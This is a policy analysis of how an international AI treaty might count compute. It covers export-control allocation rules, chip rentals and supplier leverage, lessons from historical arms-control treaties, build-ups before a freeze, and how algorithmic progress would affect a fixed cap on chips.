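The country allocation covered only chips that needed an individual licence, not all the chips in a country's territory. Thirty buyers could together exceed it in a single year by each purchasing the small amount allowed without such a licence. Companies that passed a security review had separate allowances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that once a company was approved, its chips would stop counting against the host country's allocation. Chips could therefore leave the national total without being moved,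 because their owner's legal status had changed. By 2027 one such company could have installed more than six times the country's allocation.

The largest cloud companies would have faced a different limit. A company from the partner group could have applied for a single approval to build almost anywhere, but it would have had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power inside the group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have counted everything the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, and required a twice-yearly report on the chips at each site.

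The 7% limit was a ratio, so a company with a million H100-equivalents could have put up to 70,000 in the Emirates, and twice as many if it doubled its total. The country allocation, by contrast, was a fixed cap. The ratio could still have allowed a large buildup in one country. If American companies together owned 20 million H100-equivalents and each used its full 7%, they could have put 1.4 million in one Gulf state, about 70% of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

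The Framework also counted compute by user. Approved companies could rent chips to customers based outside the partner group for running finished models, but not for training the most advanced models. The Framework combined all four rules because each closed a gap that another left open.

The alliance rule was its most controversial part. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* objected that the country groups divided the European Union's internal market. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the partner list, so Poland, a NATO ally, faced the same allocation as the United Arab Emirates. Rhodium also thought some of the ratios and caps defied market logic and might soon be out of date. The bureau had set the company allowances about 12 months behind the compute it expected leading developers to need, and wrote that forecast into the rule as fixed numbers for three years.

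Nobody found out how well the rules would have worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework and would not enforce it. The rule stayed on the books, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) confirmed a year later, and the government formally removed most of it only in November 2026. The US government could write these counting rules alone, and drop them without consulting anyone, because it controlled the sale of the chips. A treaty partner would want a say in writing or dropping such rules, and would need some way to check the companies' reports.

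### Chinese companies that rent compute abroad

The rule that removed the Framework put more weight on who uses the chips. It took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it should stop companies from evading export restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain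 a licence.

The US government had long applied the same test to buyers. In June 2026 it confirmed that the licence requirement applies to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reported. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore counts as Chinese, whether it buys chips or rents them.

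The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts American companies there if the exporter reports the sales. The US government apparently trusts American owners of chips in Malaysia more than Malaysian owners.

A small amount of renting can change the ratio considerably, because China's total is much smaller. Suppose the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million, and Chinese companies rented 500,000 of the American ones. That would be only 2.5% of American compute, but it would add a quarter to China's, and the ratio counted by user would be 7.8:1 instead of 10:1.

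In treaty talks, the United States could argue that rented chips should count against China's allowance. China could answer that they should not, because Washington has just shown how easily it can restrict such rentals. A compromise might count only long contracts that neither government could cancel. The parties would also have to decide what counts as use, since a Chinese company that pays for answers from an American model uses American chips without renting any.

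### Allies that make the chips

South Korea has no publicly known major AI data centre in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so it would add almost nothing to an American alliance's total compute. Yet Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that Huawei's AI chips depended entirely on imported Korean high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. American restrictions of December 2024 cut off these imports. Press reports six months earlier had given Huawei time to stockpile, but it later ran short of memory.

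Taiwan and the Netherlands have similar influence. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips for American designers. New American rules had made TSMC and other foreign manufacturers wary of Chinese customers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, but Chinese factories use older Dutch and Japanese equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments had restricted spare parts and upgrades but refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China. Rhodium thought this could undermine the American effort to slow Chinese chip production.

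A count of existing chips doesn't measure any of this power. In the invented example, suppose A and B both plan to double the compute they have at home, and 4 of B's 6 new units need memory from one of A's allies. If the ally supplies it, A ends the year with 120 units and B with 12, so the ratio by territory stays at 10:1. If the ally refuses, B ends the year with 8 units and the ratio rises to 15:1, even though the ally has no more chips than before.

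B would therefore want more than a fair count of stocks, and might ask for guaranteed supplies up to its ceiling, since an allowance is worth little to a state that cannot buy the chips. The United States could not promise this alone, because the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments make their own decisions. A strict freeze on stocks would make supply less important while it lasted, but the suppliers would still decide who could rebuild fastest if the freeze collapsed.

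Taiwan is also a problem for the territory rule. Beijing regards the island as part of China, so even a list of chips by owner and location would touch on a dispute that both governments usually try to keep out of technical agreements.

### British and French missiles

The Soviet Union faced four nuclear rivals, three of them allied with one another, and for years it tried to have British and French missiles counted with the American ones. In SALT I it claimed a right to extra submarines, based on a joint allowance of 50 modern missile submarines for the United States and its allies, 41 of them American. The United States rejected the claim. SALT II set equal ceilings, again without taking British or French forces into account.

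The demand returned in talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. In December 1982 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to keep only as many of these missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, which he put at 162, if the United States deployed none. Each alliance would have had 162 missiles, but the United States, the only other country in the talks, would have had none of its own. The United States refused to bargain over forces it did not control, and Britain and France insisted that theirs were independent. The talks broke down in November 1983.

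At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French forces. The treaty he signed with Ronald Reagan the next year eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but did not limit British or French forces. West Germany's 72 shorter-range Pershing missiles, whose warheads the United States held, remained an obstacle in the negotiations because Moscow wanted them gone. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by promising to dismantle them once the treaty was carried out, which shows that an ally can help secure a treaty without joining it.

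Moscow could concede because its own arsenal was much larger than Britain's and France's. Allied forces matter more when the limits are low. If each superpower has 10,000 warheads and the allies have 500, the allies add 5% to one side. If the superpowers cut to 1,000 each, the same 500 add 50%. Russia's recent demand to include Britain and France would therefore matter more after deep cuts.

B is in a weaker position than the Soviet Union was. A's allies own an eighth as much compute as A, but their 10 units are still more than B has, so B's government would find it hard to leave them out of the count.

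### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

NATO and the Warsaw Pact once agreed to count by alliance. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, limited each side to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023). It also limited any one country to about a third of the two alliances' combined total. For tanks this meant 13,300 out of 40,000, so the Soviet Union could have at most two-thirds of its alliance's allowance.

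The treaty's ceilings also depended on territory, since they applied only to weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals. States could avoid a compute cap in the same way by using data centres outside the area it covers.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set equal ceilings, but it forced steep cuts on the Soviet armed forces and barely affected NATO's, according to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*. A similar limit on AI would fall on the United States. If the parties fixed the world's total compute at its present level and allowed no country more than a third, the United States would have to give up more than half of its roughly 75% share, and China would give up nothing. The United States would be very unlikely to accept this, but a looser limit on any one country's share could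 still reassure an alliance's smaller members as well as its rivals.

### When a third state changes sides

The 1990 *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* defined its two groups by the alliance treaties each member had signed in 1948, 1949 or 1955. Its preamble also recognised every member's right to belong to an alliance or not. The Warsaw Pact dissolved within eight months. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, and its successor states had to divide the Soviet allowance among themselves in May 1992.

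In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO. They were together allowed about 3,500 tanks under the eastern group's ceiling. Moving that allowance to NATO would have changed the equal limits of 20,000 tanks per group to about 23,500 for NATO and 16,500 for the eastern group, without either side building any tanks.

Later that year the members agreed to replace the alliance ceilings with two limits for each country, one on the weapons it owned and one on all weapons on its territory, including those of foreign armies. The amended treaty also let other European states join. But NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, so it never took effect. Russia stopped observing the original treaty in 2007 and formally left in 2023.

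An AI treaty would be just as sensitive to states changing sides. If A's allies left the alliance with their 10 units, the alliance ratio would fall from 15:1 to 13.3:1. If they joined B, it would fall to 5:1. A pair of limits like those of 1999 would avoid the problem. A could own at most 80 units anywhere, and each state that hosted A's companies would have a limit on all the chips on its soil. These limits would stay the same if a state changed sides, though the switch would still affect who was likely to help whom in a war. But every host would have to sign, including states with no part in the rivalry and little reason to limit themselves.

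A third state could also build a frontier programme. Ten new units in a neutral country would not change the ratio between A and B under any of the four rules, but B would then face a second rival larger than itself. A state starting from nothing would need around two years or more, based on building times estimated by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and that might be long enough to renegotiate. A state that took over foreign-owned chips already on its territory could have a programme within days.

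## Building up before a freeze

An agreement must settle when to count compute as well as whose compute to count. If each state may keep whatever compute it has on a baseline date, every AI chip it installs before then raises its allowance for as long as the freeze lasts. States that expect a freeze therefore have a reason to build up their compute first.

A state may also build something as a bargaining chip, to give up in return for a concession. A rival can hardly tell whether the state is building to keep or to trade, because both begin with construction, and the state may later decide to keep what it meant to trade.

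### Raising the baseline

Suppose again that state A has 10 units of compute and state B has 1, and that each could double its stock before the baseline date.

| | B waits | B doubles |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10 and 1 (10:1) | 10 and 2 (5:1) |
| A doubles | 20 and 1 (20:1) | 20 and 2 (10:1) |

If both double, the ratio is frozen at 10:1, just as if both had waited, but both have paid for the extra compute and the world has 22 units instead of 11. Each still has reason to double, regardless of what the other does. If B waits, doubling gives A a ratio of 20:1 instead of 10:1. If B doubles, doubling keeps A's ratio at 10:1 instead of letting it fall to 5:1. The same reasoning applies to B. A planned freeze intended to slow AI down could therefore double the compute available for it before the freeze takes effect.

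If A starts with ten units and B with one, B can halve the ratio by buying one unit, and A must then buy ten to restore it. Building up is therefore cheaper for B, as long as someone will sell to it. If A or its allies control the supply, only A can double its stock, and the freeze fixes the ratio at 20:1. The expectation of a freeze would then have caused the shift in power that the freeze was meant to prevent.

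Around 1980, after building up its own medium-range nuclear forces, the Soviet Union proposed that both sides freeze such forces in Europe. By the end of 1979 it had about 140 launchers in service for its new SS-20 medium-range missile (Huisken, 1980, *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*). *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020) explains that the Soviet Union would have kept the SS-20s it had deployed, while the United States would have cancelled new missiles it had not yet deployed. The United States refused. The Soviet Union probably didn't build the SS-20 with a freeze in mind, since it was replacing older missiles, but a freeze is most attractive to a state that has just finished building.

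A state can also raise its baseline by claiming more weapons than it has. When SALT I was signed in 1972, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had 42 modern missile submarines in service or under construction, but the Soviet Union claimed 48. President Nixon accepted the higher figure over the objections of his chief negotiator, and Huisken reports that the United States later confirmed its own estimate. Each extra submarine in the baseline was one the Soviet Union could add without retiring older launchers.

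### The battleship *Mutsu*

The opening American proposal at the 1921 Washington conference would have scrapped most capital ships still under construction, including the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. The Japanese delegates insisted that the ship was complete. According to Warshipsresearch (2017), a naval history blog, their navy had commissioned her on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened.

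There is little sign that Japan hurried the ship to beat the conference, although the timing looks suspicious. In February 1921, months before the United States invited anyone to Washington, the British government told Parliament that it expected the *Mutsu* to be completed in the middle of the year (Hansard (1921)). The ship was late by that forecast, but there was still room for the dispute because a ship can be commissioned before every part of it is finished.

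Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain wanted compensation. The United States completed two more battleships of the West Virginia class and gave up the *Delaware* and the *North Dakota*, both 12 years old, according to the treaty's replacement table in the National Library of New Zealand. Britain built two new ships. The original American plan would have left two battleships with 16-inch guns, one American and one Japanese. The compromise over the *Mutsu* left seven such ships, which were among the most powerful afloat, with three in the American navy, two in the British and two in the Japanese.

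Workers stopped building another American ship of the same class, the *Washington*, on 8 February 1922, two days after the treaty was signed, when it was 75.9% complete (Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47)*). An AI freeze that counted only finished data centres would give a government with half-built ones good reason to rush them into service. If the freeze counted unfinished ones too, states would have reason to start projects they might never complete.

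### Large tests before the test ban

A gap between signing a limit and applying it creates the same incentive. On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit applied only from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months later. Both countries carried out tests above the limit in between, the United States as late as March 1976. The delay also gave negotiators time to work on a companion treaty for peaceful nuclear explosions. By contrast, SALT I had left only about five weeks between its signing and the last date for starting new silos, too little time to begin many.

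States can destroy extra weapons later, but they keep what they learned from testing. A cap on training runs would have the same problem. Developers could train systems above the limit before it took effect and then keep using them, as they could under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The delay would matter more for AI because compute grows so quickly. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for sales, it would grow about fivefold in 21 months.

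### How a bargaining chip becomes a programme

American officials relied heavily on bargaining chips during the SALT years. According to the U.S. Department of State, Nixon began his second term by stressing the need for a strong defence, primarily to have bargaining chips with Brezhnev. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that his administration wanted new weapons to get the talks moving, and that it argued these weapons might be even more necessary if the talks failed.

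Critics and scholars soon wrote about the practice, among them Bresler and Gray (1977) in *The bargaining chip and SALT*. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, explained why such weapons are hard to trade away. A rival will make concessions to remove a weapon only if it believes that the other state would otherwise keep it. The government therefore has to fund the weapon, test it and argue in public that the country needs it. This creates jobs and careers that depend on the programme, and it persuades people who had no opinion before. Keeping an obsolete weapon to trade has a similar effect, because officials must find new uses for it.

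Hayes also thought that one state's bargaining chip leads its rival to build one too. If two equally armed states negotiate and only one has a spare programme to offer, the other must give up part of its real strength and falls behind. Each therefore wants a spare programme to offset its rival's. If the talks fail, or leave some of these programmes out, both states are better armed than when they started.

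The American strategic cruise missile followed this course for most of its history. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird proposed developing a new one in June 1972, within a month of SALT I, that would fly low enough to evade radar. Huisken finds that neither Laird nor his head of research had a convincing military reason for it. It was meant partly to make the Soviet Union negotiate over its own naval cruise missiles, which it had apparently refused to discuss.

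The Navy did not expect the programme to last. In *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, Engel describes a phone call that month in which a staff officer told Walter Locke, who worked on the missile, to spend the money on work the Navy could use afterwards, because the Pentagon apparently expected to cancel the programme within a year. In December 1974 a Pentagon review kept two separate cruise missiles in development, partly because two visible programmes would be useful in the talks.

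By 1975 the cruise missile worried the Soviet Union a great deal, so the United States could have traded it, but American defence officials had come to want it. "We cannot abandon these types of weapons," Defence Secretary James Schlesinger insisted, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *SALT II*. When Henry Kissinger later put together a deal that would have given up the missile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously opposed it. President Gerald Ford had said he would not go against their judgement, as a participant recalled for the Naval Submarine League. By June 1978 the programme was emerging as the most expensive weapons development in the Defense Department's history, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010).

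SALT II, signed in 1979, did little to restrain long-range cruise missiles. The treaty let each side arm 120 aircraft with them without giving up any multiple-warhead missiles. At 20 missiles per existing bomber, 120 aircraft could carry 2,400, and the United States planned to produce 3,400. A protocol barred both sides from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, but only until the end of 1981, and it allowed testing to continue.

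Civilians at the top of the Pentagon kept the missile programme alive, which is not what Hayes's theory would predict. Much of the military disliked the missile. Engel reports that the admirals in charge of aircraft carriers saw the anti-ship version as a threat to their aircraft's missions, and that the Air Force had to be forced to accept the air-launched one. The programme's most important defender was the deputy secretary, William Clements, who had been looking for weapons that would give the United States leverage and became one of the missile's greatest enthusiasts. The missile's vague purpose also helped, because people who wanted different missiles could all support it.

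Supporters of the cruise missile also learned to protect it from negotiators. The Heritage Foundation's *More Tasks for U.S. Cruise Missiles* urged the Joint Chiefs to write a formal military requirement for a conventional version, partly to slow efforts to bargain it away.

The Soviet reaction fits Hayes's other prediction. In August 1975 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger that the American plans would force Moscow to pay for better air defences and a cruise missile programme of its own, neither of which it had planned. American officials revealed in February 1979 that the Soviet Union was testing a long-range air-launched cruise missile. The United States had meanwhile cut its own air defences almost to nothing.

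The United States eventually traded away the ground-launched cruise missile in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, 15 years after Laird's proposal. It kept the sea-launched version, the Tomahawk, which became famous in the Gulf War of 1991.

### Whether bargaining chips produce agreements

The 1987 treaty is the best case for building up before a freeze. The United States destroyed 846 missiles, most of which it had deployed only after 1983, and the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025) argues that building weapons while negotiating helped produce this treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and START, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces. He wants the United States to do it again, starting with 25 to 50 extra warheads on existing missiles, because he thinks Russia and China have no reason to limit an arms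 race if only they are racing.

Woolf doubts that the weapons caused the agreements. When the American medium-range missiles arrived in Europe in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. It returned in 1985, and the talks made real progress only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had economic and political reasons to want arms control. START took nine years, partly because negotiators needed counting rules for all the new American weapons. Officials had defended one of those weapons, the MX missile, as something to trade, but it "never really served as a bargaining chip". Woolf also points out that a government cannot use a weapon to show a lasting commitment to build while also treating it as expendable.

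The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can test how the 1980s would have gone without the missiles. Woolf's evidence shows that a build-up doesn't reliably lead a rival to make a deal, and may keep it away from talks for years. But it doesn't show that Gorbachev would have destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did if the United States had had none to trade.

A government that built a data centre to trade away would find it even harder to give up than a missile. The data centre would earn money from its first day, and companies and hospitals would soon come to depend on it.

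### Stockpiling AI chips

Companies have bought AI hardware ahead of government limits. In 2024, for example, Huawei stockpiled South Korean memory to prepare for a shortage. But a company expecting a shortage would stockpile whether or not it thought anyone would count its chips on a baseline date.

Stockpiles of chip parts would complicate a freeze. If the agreement counted only finished AI chips, a state could store memory and unfinished processors and assemble them if the agreement collapsed. If it counted the parts too, states would have reason to buy as many as they could before the baseline date.

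Companies are building data centres to serve customers and compete with one another. Expectation of a freeze explains the present boom poorly, because there is no agreed limit to prepare for. If governments began to negotiate a freeze seriously, better evidence of building in anticipation would be orders that bunched up just before a proposed baseline date, or AI chips that owners installed but left idle. Even then, ordinary growth would hide much of the build-up. A company whose stock of chips normally grows 2.5-fold in a year could triple it without looking unusual.

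### Choosing a baseline

Governments could reduce the incentive to build by choosing a different baseline or limiting something other than current stocks. Suppose state A doubles its stock from 10 units to 20 during the last year of negotiations, while state B stays at 1.

| Rule | Stocks allowed to A and B | What it rewards | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks at signing | 20 and 1 | Building during the talks | A current inventory |
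| Stocks a year earlier | 10 and 1 | Having built early | Sales and customs records for that date |
| Average of three yearly counts | 13.3 and 1 | Having been large for years | Inventories for all three dates |
| Equal limit on new production | 20 and 1 at first | Owning a large stock already | Factory output and imports |
| Closing named facilities | 10 and 1, if A's new sites close | Keeping old sites to offer for closure | A list of sites and what they hold |
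| Standstill when talks open | 10 and 1 | Having built before the talks | An opening inventory and checks during the talks |

Basing a freeze on stocks at a past date removes the reward for a late rush, but it would require large cuts when stocks are growing fast. If they grow 2.5-fold a year, returning to last year's level would mean every state switching off 60% of its compute. The parties could avoid this by basing the total on present stocks and only the ratio on past ones. In the example, the total is 21 units and last year's ratio was 10:1, so A would get 19.1 units and B 1.9. A would lose almost all the relative advantage of its rush, but the world would keep the extra compute.

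Each government would also favour the date that gave it the largest share, and would want to overstate what it had then. Even submarine counts can be disputed, as the six disputed Soviet submarines show, and AI chips are much easier to misreport. A Chinese company that wanted credit for smuggled chips would have to admit to having them, which could expose its suppliers. A state could also claim chips that had already broken.

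Averaging reduces the benefit of a late rush but still gives it some weight. However, it can be unfair to a follower that is catching up. If A had held 10 units for three years while B grew from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 1, A's average would be 10 and B's only 0.57. That is a ratio of almost 18:1, although the real ratio at the end was 10:1.

Under a limit on new production, states would not have to argue about past build-ups, because existing stocks would not increase anyone's future allowance. A would keep its extra 10 units until they wore out. The limit would have to be equal or fixed in advance, because if it were based on each state's current output, states would just race to build chip factories instead of data centres.

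An agreement could name the facilities to close, as the Washington Treaty named the ships to scrap. This would let it single out the newest or most worrying sites, but a state can fight to keep any site on the list, as Japan did with the battleship *Mutsu*. Closing a building is also not enough, because its owner can install the AI chips elsewhere. The agreement would have to require the owner to destroy the chips or hand them over.

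If both sides accept an interim standstill before they start building, it prevents a race while talks continue. A standstill is also easier to agree on when neither side has much to protect. Cooper, who favours a limited build-up in existing weapons, proposes an immediate freeze on two newer kinds: certain nuclear-armed or intercontinental hypersonic weapons, and weapons that attack from orbit.

Even a temporary freeze gives the side it favours little reason to finish negotiating a permanent treaty. The SALT talks ran into this problem. The 1972 freeze was meant to be temporary, and its text said that it should not prejudice the terms of a permanent treaty. Huisken reports that the Soviet Union nevertheless wanted to keep its larger number of launchers in the next agreement, while the United States expected equal numbers. When Kissinger went to Moscow in March 1974 to break the deadlock,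 Brezhnev's only counter-offer was to extend the freeze and add a limit on multiple-warhead missiles.

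## Algorithmic progress under a fixed cap

A treaty can freeze each state's stock of AI chips, but researchers will keep finding ways to get more out of every chip. Whether the balance of power holds then depends on how fast methods improve and how soon one side's discoveries reach the other.

### Effective compute

Analysts combine chips and methods in one quantity, effective compute:

E = C × A

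C is physical compute, and A is the efficiency of the methods that use it, relative to the methods of some starting date. If better methods reach the same result with a quarter of the compute, A rises from 1 to 4, and 10 units of compute do the work that used to take 40. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho counts better training data as well as better algorithms towards A.

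A freeze fixes C but not A. The table shows what could happen over two years.

| Case | E at the start | E after two years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute frozen at 10 and 1; both sides share methods that triple A each year | 10 and 1 | 90 and 9 | 10:1 |
| Compute frozen at 10 and 1; the leader's A grows fourfold a year in secret, the follower's twofold | 10 and 1 | 160 and 4 | 40:1 |
| Equal cap of 10; the same two rates | 10 and 10 | 160 and 40 | 4:1 |
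| Compute frozen at 10 and 1; the leader's A grows twofold a year, the follower's fourfold | 10 and 1 | 40 and 16 | 2.5:1 |

In the first case the ratio stays the same, but both states become much stronger. If a decisive cyberweapon took 50 units, as in the earlier example, the leader could build it in the second year, and the follower could not build it until the fourth.

Under the equal cap, neither state can gain by buying more chips, so each has more reason to spend its money and talent on better algorithms, which a rival can't detect by satellite.

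A secret lead in methods doesn't have to keep growing, though. Suppose the leader's efficiency grows fourfold a year and the follower copies every advance six months later. The leader's A then stays at twice the follower's, and the ratio of effective compute at 20:1. That ratio rises only if copying takes longer or progress speeds up. If efficiency grew a hundredfold a year, the same six-month delay would make the leader's A ten times the follower's.

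### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the growth of A range from less than twofold a year to about sixtyfold. The eight-month halving time that CNAS cited, equivalent to an almost threefold gain each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the gains from 2012 to 2023 from individual inventions and got a lower figure. Gundlach's later analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held data and model size fixed and got an even lower one. The sixtyfold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracked the model that used the least training compute to reach each level of capability.

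| Source | Yearly growth in efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Known inventions, at the scale of large models |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3-fold | The main stage of training |
| Epoch AI | About 10-fold | All training, including data and later refinement |
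| MIRI | About 60-fold | The cheapest model at each level of capability |

Over a two-year freeze, 10 units of compute would become about 26 units of effective compute at the lowest rate and 36,000 at the highest. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the 10 units would become 1,000.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have to draw trend lines through a handful of models. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

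The statistical models have problems too. Ho's earlier work assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. A critic calculated that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as low as a ninth of Ho's estimate.

The estimates also measure different things. A developer can reach last year's level with little compute by training on the outputs of last year's best model, but this doesn't help anyone build a better one. MIRI's figure includes this kind of catching up, so it is a poor guide to how fast a leader's abilities would grow under a freeze. It is more relevant to how soon a small, hidden group of chips could do what once took a large data centre.

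### Why prices fall faster than efficiency rises

Progress looks even faster when measured by price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question.

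This figure measures the price of running finished models, which also falls when chips get cheaper and when companies accept lower profits, so it is not an estimate of A. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors arrive.

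*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It tried to separate algorithmic progress from the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, it looked only at open models, which anyone can download and run. It then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for algorithms, according to the passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Of these causes, only algorithmic progress would raise a state's effective compute if its stock of chips could not grow.

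Price trends also depend on the unit being priced. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before they answer, and the amount of text they produced grew faster than its price fell. Under a freeze, that reasoning would use scarce chip time.

A freeze measured in H100-equivalents would miss some progress in hardware as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. A state that replaced old chips with new ones of the same peak speed could therefore do more work without exceeding its limit.

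### What would widen the gap

A state with more chips can test more ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Companies with fewer chips find it harder to run experiments. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

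Economists often assume that multiplying all past research effort by some factor multiplies efficiency by that factor to the power *r*. If research effort is proportional to compute and neither side learns from the other, a leader with ten times the compute would gradually approach an efficiency 10^*r* times as high as its rival's. The ratio of effective compute would rise from 10:1 and eventually level off at about 32:1 if *r* is 0.5, or 100:1 if *r* is 1.

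Some improvements also help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without certain inventions and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute, whatever the size of the model. The main exception was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM design. In Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer with 30 times the compute therefore got about four times the efficiency gain from the same published idea.

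This makes A harder to define. A 30:1 ratio of compute becomes about 124:1 when measured in LSTM-equivalent compute, but stays 30:1 in Transformer-equivalent compute. The practical question is how much more capable the larger model is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that some improvements give everyone the same gain in capability whatever their compute, while others increase the gain from extra compute. The second kind widens the gap between two states even when both have the improvements.

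Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they reconstructed (measured logarithmically) to the Transformer and to a better division of compute between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. The evidence is suggestive at best, because their largest models were tiny and the conclusion requires extending the trend over about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for this dependence on scale in data on published models and judged it negligible.

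If this is right, a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth, because some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from a few old ones that helped more as training runs grew. Those gains would stop increasing once the runs stopped growing. The leader would keep its existing advantage from scale, but neither side would gain more by increasing scale further.

AI systems that do research could widen the gap much faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute, which is close to what a freeze would require. Their answer depends on three effects:

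- how much extra research effort raises efficiency
- how much better AI raises research effort
- how much higher efficiency improves AI.

They express each effect as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three effects exceeds 1. By their rough estimate, this requires each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and say it has been increasing. A leader with ten times as many chips to run its artificial researchers could pull away if it crossed the threshold first, even if its stock of chips never changed.

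### What would narrow it

Methods rarely stay secret for long. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that most advances in the United States or China soon spread to the other country or are stolen by its spies. He sees no strong evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out what it did and catch up.

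*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and found that shared progress, where publication matters most, cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. It also found large differences between companies. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek about twice as efficiently. These differences mattered more for small models than at the frontier, where compute explained 80–90% of performance. Even so, an equal cap on chips could leave two states far from equal in AI capability.

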